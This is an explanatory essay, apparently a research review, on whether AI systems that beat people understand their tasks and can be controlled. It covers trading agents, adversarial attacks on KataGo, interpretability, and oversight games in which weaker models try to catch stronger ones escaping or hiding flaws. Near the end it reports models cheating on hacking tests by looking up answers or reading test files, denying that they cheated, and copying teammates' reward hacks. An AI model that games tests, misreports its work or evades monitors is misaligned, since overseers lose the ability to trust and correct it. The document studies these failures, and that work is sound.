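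The agents appeared to trade on the news. They favored companies with good headlines, and the two models Wang examined most closely gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Wang then hid the headlines from both models and, in other runs, assigned each company's headlines to a different company. Neither change measurably reduced the models' returns. Returns could still have fallen by a few percentage points, within the margins of error, but a trader who profited from understanding the news should do clearly worse after reading about the wrong company.

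A test that gets the timing of news wrong can make trading on that news look more profitable than it is. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a company's stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to gain 0.32% a trade, because a headline from 4:05 p.m. was treated as known when the market closed at 4:00. With correct times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% a trade.

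Models may also remember the past market they are tested on. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled how individual stocks had moved in 2022, and its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. In an earlier test, FINSABER, Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues ran language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks. The advantages that previous papers had reported largely disappeared, even though the models had probably read about most of those years, which should have helped them. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell.

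Wang's models were small or mid-size, had no tools and traded only the largest companies, whose prices reflect news quickly. Stronger systems with better information may do better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system built around language-model analysts. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but the account ran on fixed fallback rules during that time, so its profit is no evidence that the models understood anything. It also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

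### Who gets to report a profit

People who lose money are less likely to talk about it. In an earlier contest by Barton and colleagues, 3,505 accounts, all using the same language model, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The typical account lost about half its value, but 16% made a profit. More than 500 owners could truthfully have said that AI made them money, and someone who heard only from them would have thought the system worked well.

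The same caution applies to founders of AI forecasting companies. One told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances its bets so that a general rise or fall in prices has little effect. Suppose 100 companies with no skill each run such a portfolio for a year, and their returns have a standard deviation of 15%. About five will be ahead by 25% or more through luck, and those five are the most likely to give talks and attract investors. A single company can also produce a misleading result by trying many strategies and describing only the one that worked.

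The founder who turned $35 into $2 million multiplied his money by about 57,000, which is harder to explain in this way. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, whatever stakes he chooses, because with a higher chance he would come out ahead on average. Of a million such gamblers, at most about 17 could be expected to succeed, and far fewer than a million people run AI forecasting companies. If the story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation, although anyone who loses $35 can easily try again, which improves the odds. Alexander believes the founder but gives no trading record that others could check.

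Even if the profit came from skill, the skill may have been mostly diligence. Alexander thinks these systems earn money partly by working through many small markets that nobody else has had time to examine. A person with unlimited time might find the same bets.

### Disturbing one part of an agent

Profits are weak evidence of how an agent reaches its decisions. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one part of an agent at a time and observed the effects. They replayed a month of prices for about 100 US stocks. One agent chose its own tools and actions, and another followed a fixed sequence of steps.

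One experiment gave the agents false information about what they owned. The agent that chose its own actions was always told that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The stock happened to go up, which raised the agent's return from 7.81% to 9.83%. But its returns also became more volatile, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 5.72 to 5.28. Judged by profit alone, the false information would have seemed to improve the agent.

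The fixed-sequence agent's input always showed it as owning some of the stock, so it kept selling. After it had sold everything, its further sales became bets that the price would fall. It lost 61% of its money, compared with a gain of 0.91% without the interference. Yan and colleagues found that the timing of its trades was about as good as before.

Both agents made the same mistake, and the direction of the market determined which of them profited. A person who had bought a stock every day and still saw none in the account would suspect an error, because purchases, cash and holdings depend on one another. On Grimm's account, failing to notice the error counts against understanding. But the agents may have had little chance to notice it if their designers gave them no easy way to compare past orders with current holdings. The test also covered only one month and ignored trading costs, so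 the exact returns mean little.

### Programs that learn to collude

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji provide the clearest case of profit without understanding. In their simulated markets, several programs trade on private information about what a share is worth. The programs learn to earn more than they would by competing, without communicating or intending to cooperate.

A small example shows why holding back pays. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price. They buy amounts x and y, and their buying raises the price by x + y dollars. The profit of the trader who buys x is

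x(1 − x − y)

If each trader buys the amount that earns the most given what the other buys, both buy 1/3 and earn 0.111. If both buy only 1/4, they earn 0.125 each. But that arrangement is hard to sustain, because a trader who expects the other to buy 1/4 can earn 0.141 by buying 3/8. To hold back together, people would normally need an agreement, or at least an idea of what the other was doing. Holding back also hurts other investors, because the price rises by only $0.50 instead of $0.67 and reveals less of what the traders know.

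The programs use a simple method called Q-learning. Each has a table with a score for every combination of situation and possible order. After each trade, it adjusts one score using the profit it made and its estimate of later profit. It usually chooses the order with the highest score and sometimes tries another at random. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of work on pricing programs, points out that Q-learning treats each price level as completely independent, so a program can't apply what it learns about a price of $10.00 to a price of $10.01.

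Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which such programs come to collude. In the first, they learn to respond to aggressive trading in kind, and the threat of retaliation restrains them all. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains that this works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too great. The second, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", works even in efficient markets. Large orders sometimes lose a lot of money by chance. A program that suffers such a loss lowers its score for large orders and may stop trying them, and so never learn that they would have been profitable on average. When all the programs have this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

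In this second case the programs profit because they learn badly. They have no concept of a company, a rival or an agreement, and they could not answer any of Hills's questions about why their strategy works. But the evidence comes from simulations, and even there programs do not always collude. *Algorithmic collusion* describes pricing programs that competed when they could not see each other's prices or gave too little weight to future profits.

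### Lasting profit in unlike markets

Someone could still argue that lasting profit in very different markets would be hard to explain without understanding. Each shortcut works only under certain conditions. A fast program needs slower rivals, a bet on technology stocks needs those stocks to rise, and collusion works only if other programs also hold back. Luck becomes a less likely explanation as the record grows. A system that made money for ten years in shares, currencies and election bets, even when the rules changed, would probably need some model of how those markets work.

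The argument is good, but one simple rule may succeed in many markets. In 2012 Tobias Moskowitz, Yao Hua Ooi and Lasse Pedersen examined 58 futures markets for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. They found that prices that had risen over the past year tended to keep rising for a while, and those that had fallen tended to keep falling. A program needs only past prices to trade on this pattern. A fair test of understanding would therefore subtract the profits of such rules from the system's profits, as Wang did for US stocks.

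No published live test so far provides the kind of record required to support this argument. The tests last weeks or months, and success in one market has not carried over reliably to another. The closest evidence is a claim by the founder with the market-neutral portfolio, who told Alexander that his company had also beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by margins similar to its lead in stocks. A complete record of those trades over several years, including abandoned strategies, would be much stronger evidence than any of the profits reported here.

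## Tests that separate understanding from success

When a good score may come from a shortcut, the most useful test is one that the shortcut would probably fail. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues, for example, that accuracy on physics problems cannot separate understanding physics from having seen similar problems before. Researchers have therefore tested systems on cases designed to make them fail, small variations on easy questions, and new tasks that depend on the same law as the original ones. They have also inspected systems' internal workings, and some have checked whether people can learn anything from a system.

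### A trap in the game of Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned, and it could look up how KataGo's network would evaluate any position. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

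The attacker trapped KataGo by letting it surround a small group of stones, then closing in on the ring of KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo failed to rescue the ring in time and lost all of it at once. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched so deeply that one move would take over an hour on a good home computer. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

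The attacker otherwise played poorly and lost to ordinary amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned its trap from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

A person who knows how capture works can see that a ring of stones is as vulnerable as any other group. KataGo evidently judged the safety of groups by a method that works for the usual shapes but not for rings. The flaw didn't show in its ordinary games, presumably because such rings hardly ever arise there. On Grimm's account, the flaw is a gap in understanding, because KataGo did not grasp what the ring's survival depended on.

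People have blind spots too. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found that strong chess players who spotted a familiar way to force checkmate often missed a quicker one on the same board. We still say these players understand chess. The Go contest was also lopsided, because the attacker could practice endlessly against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Nobody can practice that way against a grandmaster. One blind spot is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. Its response after someone points out the mistake is more informative, since a novice can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation.

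KataGo had much more trouble. Its developers started some of its practice games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker further (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024), and it beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games even when KataGo searched deeply. They also trained KataGo for nine rounds against successively newer attackers. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% at a moderate search depth. Building a Go program around a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

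A reader's comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* offers two explanations. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, apart from one or two bugs that training could remove, or it might have so many errors that there is always another to exploit. The results of Tseng and colleagues suggest something in between. Most of their reliable new attacks still used rings, in shapes that people find no harder to handle than the old ones, so KataGo seems to have learned one shape after another without learning what the shapes have in common. They also found one quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

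The defenses did make some attacks harder to carry out and less reliable, so a lot more training of this kind might eventually work. Even then, surviving the attacks would prove less than failing them does, because a better attacker might still succeed.

### Easy questions in several versions

Hostile cases are hard to construct, and few users will ever encounter one. A simpler test uses questions that almost anyone can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that memorized an answer or guessed correctly once should fail when the details change.

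The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. One of the weaker models fell to 19%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its mistakes are random, it has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right. People would also score lower by this standard, since they sometimes miscount or misread. So the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Random slips are compatible with understanding, but a model that always gets one variant wrong and the others right more likely has a method that works only in some cases.

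Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time for reasoning helped far less on pictures than on text. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may still understand what steam is. Firestone warned about this kind of unrelated obstacle. The researchers chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five models had failed them, and because the failures looked absurd for such capable systems. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but the scores therefore do not show how often models fail easy questions in general.

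Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that models repeat. One picture shows a long shelf of law journals with a few gaps. Two more books would fit, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Another picture shows horses pulling a plough. The chains are taut, but the same models answered every time that they were slack. Random slips cannot explain such consistent errors. However, the models may have failed to see the gaps and the tension, which researchers could test by describing the same scenes to them in words.

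Tests that use only text avoid this problem. In an experiment that Ananya describes, Erik Arakelyan and colleagues checked whether six models drew the same conclusion when a sentence was reworded. For example, if a man has beads of perspiration on his brow, then both "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face" are true. The researchers used only sentences that the models had already judged correctly, yet after the rewording the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions on sentences from outside their training data. Poor vision can't explain these failures, so they are stronger evidence against understanding. But the models date from early 2024 or before, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

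### From orbits to the law of gravity

Astronomers could predict where the planets would be before anyone could explain why they moved as they did. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides, about which Kepler's ellipses are no help.

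In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict planetary orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, supplying the right answer for only 1% of the points. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples to fill in the rest.

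The network filled in the rest badly. The researchers then gave it more training on forces and looked for formulas that matched its answers for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying that the team was asking whether AI has made Newton's leap "so far", not whether it can.

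Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighboring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity.

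Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to the training data, which made the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. A network that saw the last 100 learned something like Kepler's method. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, but the force only roughly. The results were reversed for a network that saw only the last two, which learned something like Newton's method.

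The network that used Kepler's method also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by their scores would have rejected the one that calculated forces. On Grimm's account, that network came closer to understanding why planets move as they do, so the system with the higher score can be the one that understands less.

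*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test may destroy the knowledge researchers are looking for, because further training changes the network. Internò's team repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. The readings followed Newton's law with correlations above 0.9, even for solar systems unlike those in the training data. After further training of the kind Vafa's team used, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The network had discarded quantities that vary during an orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the odd formula above, which contains only a mass.

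The two replies conflict. Liu's implies that the original network never had the information it needed, while Internò's implies that such a network has the law and then loses it in further training. Neither reply shows that the network could use the law on a new task, as Hills's account requires. A physicist who forgot Newton's law whenever she started a new problem would get little credit for knowing it. But further training is an odd way to set a problem, because it is closer to altering the physicist's brain than to asking her a question.

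Researchers can explain a new task to a language model in words. In another experiment that Ananya describes, researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where each column counts up to eight before it carries. The answer is 100, not 89 as it would be in base ten. GPT-4 did better than guessing but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar sums. The Freeciv forecasts and the tests in which models had to use a concept they had just defined follow the same logic. As with any altered case, the test is convincing only while base-nine sums are rare in the training data.

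### Inside the networks

Small networks provide the clearest evidence of what happens inside a network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 hours, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorized these and got nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it started to get the others right too, a change researchers call "grokking".

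The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For each number a, it calculates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the values for a and b with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Together with a similar formula for the sine, this gives the angle of the sum. The network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c. The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other. With k = 1, the answers next to the right one score 0.998. The network adds up the results for several values of k, which widens the gap.

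Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's activity. Its answers became useless when they removed the activity for these values of k, but stayed correct when they removed nearly everything else. A stored table could not have produced answers to sums missing from the training data. The method is compact, as Wilkenfeld's account requires, but a perfect score would not have shown that the network used it. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that slightly different networks do the same sums in another way.

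Large models are much harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short questions. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out the answer in two steps rather than just recalling a sentence about Dallas. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible last words of a line were often active before it began the line. Both findings count against the idea that the model merely continues familiar strings of words.

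These methods have considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short. Explaining how a model found a proof of several hundred thousand lines is a much larger task. Researchers also find mainly what they look for. Liu and colleagues could find the force inside their network only because they already knew about it from Newton. A superhuman system may use concepts that nobody has thought of yet, and researchers could easily miss those.

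### Concepts that people can learn

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they compared the network's internal activity along the moves it rated best with its activity along worse alternatives. They treated a consistent difference as a candidate concept. To check that a candidate was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that human games already expressed well.

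Four leading grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

If the grandmasters really learned from AlphaZero, some of its advantage over people lay in ideas that a person can use, since nobody can search thousands of positions a second. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have improved partly because they got used to the puzzles. Agreeing with AlphaZero is also not quite the same as playing better.

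A system can teach people something without understanding it. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote books on chess endings after studying computer tables of perfect play, and nobody thinks the tables understood chess. AlphaZero didn't explain its ideas either, so researchers had to extract the concepts and grandmasters had to work out for themselves why the moves were good. On Hills's account, an AI system that could explain a new idea in its own words and correct a pupil's mistakes would be much better evidence of understanding.

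### When a failure has another cause

A failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that reason at length before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved the puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew, even when the researchers gave them the method. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

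Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help and partly as a joke. He pointed out that n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a list of moves soon becomes too long to write out. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 chunks of text even at five chunks a move, and the models had a limit of about 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one that worked. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed in the original paper had no solution.

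The limit on length explains only some of the failures, because the models also failed with ten disks, for which the list of moves would have fit. Small slips may explain some of the rest. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves for ten disks right, even though it may understand the method perfectly well. One model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. That failure is harder to explain by slips because it involved so few moves, though the model may have seen fewer examples of that puzzle.

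A network can also have the right knowledge and sometimes fail to use it. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on random taxi rides through Manhattan. It chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map was full of streets that do not exist. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They could tell from the network's internal activity which of 4,516 intersections the taxi had reached. They then changed this activity, as if the taxi were at an intersection next to its destination, and checked whether the network would turn toward the destination. It did so at least once for 99% of the intersections they could test, so the network was using the map.

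The mistakes occurred because the network stored intersections in overlapping codes. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could become stronger. The network then chose a turn that would have been legal at the other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely. The network represented the streets correctly but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, and its routes alone could not distinguish this from an incorrect map.

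KataGo's trouble with rings might have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with a nearly identical one with the ring broken, and found that the network's activity differed sharply at one stage of its calculation. They did not work out what the network was calculating there. Until someone does, the attacks show that KataGo misjudges rings, but not whether it lacks the right concept or fails to apply it.

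The table matches each kind of test with the account of understanding it serves best. None of them would satisfy Searle.

| Test | Account of understanding it serves | Route without understanding that a pass helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or unusual cases | Grimm: grasping what a result depends on | Rules of thumb that work only in familiar cases |
| Variants of easy questions | Kvanvig: seeing how pieces of information are related | Stored answers and lucky guesses |
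| New tasks that depend on the same law | Hills: drawing conclusions in similar but different cases | Extending past patterns without grasping their cause |
| Looking inside | Wilkenfeld: a compact representation that the system can use | A table of memorized answers |
| Teaching people | Hills: explaining; Thurston: helping people think | An advantage that comes only from speed |

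## Whether a system that outperforms people can be controlled

A system may do what its users want or ignore them, whether it passes every test of understanding or fails them all. Controlling a system means setting its aim, foreseeing its effects, correcting it and stopping it. A bank sets the aim of a trading program by choosing what it should maximize and how much it may risk. The bank foresees the program's effects if it can tell roughly what the program will do when prices fall. It corrects the program by changing the code, and stops it by canceling its orders and shutting it down.

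People can have some of these kinds of control without the others. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote and released a worm that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread quietly, but one time in seven it copied itself even onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until thousands of computers became unusable. Morris had chosen the worm's purpose, but he did not foresee its effects and could not stop it.

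People often draw one of three conclusions about control from what a system can do:

- It outperforms us, so we cannot control it.
- It does not understand what it is doing, so it is only a tool and we can control it.
- It understands us, so it will do what we mean.

There are counterexamples to all three.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Stockfish's users can switch it off even though it outplays them, but they cannot foresee its moves. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot predict in detail what a mind much smarter than theirs will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point with chess. Someone who could always predict a champion's next move could play that move, and would then be as strong as the champion. A weaker player can still be almost certain that Stockfish will win.

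Predicting that a system will succeed, without predicting how, requires knowing its aim. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, and Stockfish can pursue it only by moving pieces on a board, so its user has little to worry about. If developers gave a much more capable system a slightly wrong aim, they would have reason for alarm, because they could expect the system to achieve that aim without knowing how.

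Whether people can control a system that outperforms them depends partly on what it is better at. Stockfish's skill at chess gives it no way to resist its user. A system that surpassed people at persuasion or at breaking into computers might be able to resist, because people rely on their own judgment and on secure computers to keep control. Proving theorems and forecasting elections give a system no direct power over its users, but the general-purpose models that now do both can also write and attack software.

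### Yampolskiy's case against control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a much stronger version of the first conclusion. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, but asks whether they can be certain of safely controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He complains that nobody has proved such control is possible, although computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before devoting resources to it.

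He distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it believes a workout would do them good.

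Yampolskiy concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," because no type of control provides both safety and control. Explicit control is dangerous, he argues, and it fails when someone gives the order "Disobey!", which the system violates whether it obeys or not. Under delegated control, the machine decides everything. He says its advice would be of little use if its values were the same as ours, and if they were different, it would have to impose them on us or replace us with people who shared them. Implicit and aligned control give up some safety for some control.

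Yampolskiy also cites a 1970 proof from cybernetics, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby showed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot regulate a mind far beyond their own, because they cannot model it. He also argues that a system that obeys everyone will obey criminals, and that giving it the ability to refuse them would let it refuse other people too.

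The "Disobey!" paradox shows only that no system can obey every conceivable order. A soldier could not obey "Disobey!" either, but armies can still control soldiers. Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns the best possible regulator, but a much worse one is often good enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather. Being able to switch a system off also requires far less knowledge of it than steering it does.

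Engineers routinely face the conflict between safety and control. A plane that lets its pilot override every safeguard also lets the pilot crash it. Designers compromise, but Yampolskiy replies that a compromise is not good enough when one mistake could end humanity. He makes a good case that nobody can be completely certain of controlling a superintelligence, but he does not show that control is unlikely. His argument also hardly applies to a system that is superhuman only at a few formal tasks.

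Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Paul Christiano says that failing to solve a problem early on is weak evidence that it has no solution. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter concede that it may be nearly impossible to control a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but they argue that its designers choose its goals and so may be able to build one that never tries. Their argument depends on setting the goals correctly, which is harder for a language model than for a chess program because nobody writes a language model's goals down as exact rules.

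### When weaker systems watch stronger ones

If people cannot supervise a system, they might use a weaker AI system that they trust to watch it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance that such oversight succeeds changes with the gap in ability between the two systems. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get away with something and a "Guard" tries to prevent it. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard has to notice it. In another, the Guard judges a debate between two Houdinis who defend opposite answers. The other two are the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

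The researchers rated the models on a chess-style scale, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's. The estimates were about 10% for the hidden flaws, 9% for the escape, 14% for Mafia and 52% for the debate. A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so 52% is close to failure. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

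These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every check has to succeed, and three checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Risk also accumulates over time. If a company took a 1% chance of permanently losing control each year, then by Engels and colleagues' formula it would have an even chance of still having control after about 69 years.

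The type of game mattered as well as the gap in ability. As models became more capable, they improved more as Guards than as Houdinis in three of the games, but more as Houdinis in the game with hidden flaws. Designers can therefore look for forms of oversight that favor the overseer. The percentages are a poor guide to real systems, since the models deceived only because the researchers told them to, most of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and the models are now old. But the results support a modest version of the first conclusion, that control tends to get harder as a system becomes more capable relative to its overseers.

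### Losing control of systems that understand nothing

US share prices collapsed for a few minutes on May 6, 2010, and recovered almost as quickly. The joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traces this "flash crash" to a fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

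Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and in the confusion some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Then the exchange's automatic brake paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

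The fund's program did what its users had told it to do, but they did not foresee how it would interact with other programs. The report may be incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost control more completely. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, and it had never retested Power Peg.

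On August 1, 2012, 212 small customer orders triggered Power Peg, an old function in Knight's trading system. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg started running on those too.

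Knight's order router understood nothing, yet the firm lost all four kinds of control over it. A reused switch gave it the wrong aim, nobody foresaw the result, the attempted correction made things worse, and stopping it took 45 minutes. The damage came from the router's speed and its connections to other systems. The trading programs that learn to collude without any concept of a rival also cause harm without understanding.

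The second conclusion is partly true, because a system that understood people might hide from its engineers or mislead them. Knight's router did neither, since it had no representation of the engineers.

### Knowing what people mean and doing it

A system can understand an instruction without following it, because following it also depends on the system's goals. A con artist, for example, may understand exactly what a victim wants and still cheat them. People who expect a system to do what they mean because it understands them are assuming that it also aims to do so.

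*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Many models instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the files that ran the test. When the models had no instructions about cheating, 37% of passes involved it. The researchers then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately. In a stricter version, they also listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

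The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the strictest one. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four models the instruction increased cheating. As cheating by web search fell, a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test's own systems. Some models may not have regarded this as cheating, but it is hard to believe that current models misunderstood a plain ban on looking up the answer.

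The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Misunderstanding the task would not explain a false denial. But a false denial does not prove a wish to deceive, because models also give wrong accounts of their own work when they have nothing to hide, like the model that misdescribed how it added two numbers.

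Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, which makes correction harder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

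People also copy their colleagues' shortcuts, and the setup may have encouraged the agents to cheat. In one experiment, Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before they had any example to copy. Some may have concluded that passing was all anyone wanted. Still, catching one agent was not enough to correct the others.

### Four combinations

Understanding and control can occur in any combination. The table counts a system as understanding if it has the abilities that Avigad requires.

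| | People kept control | People lost control |
|---|---|---|
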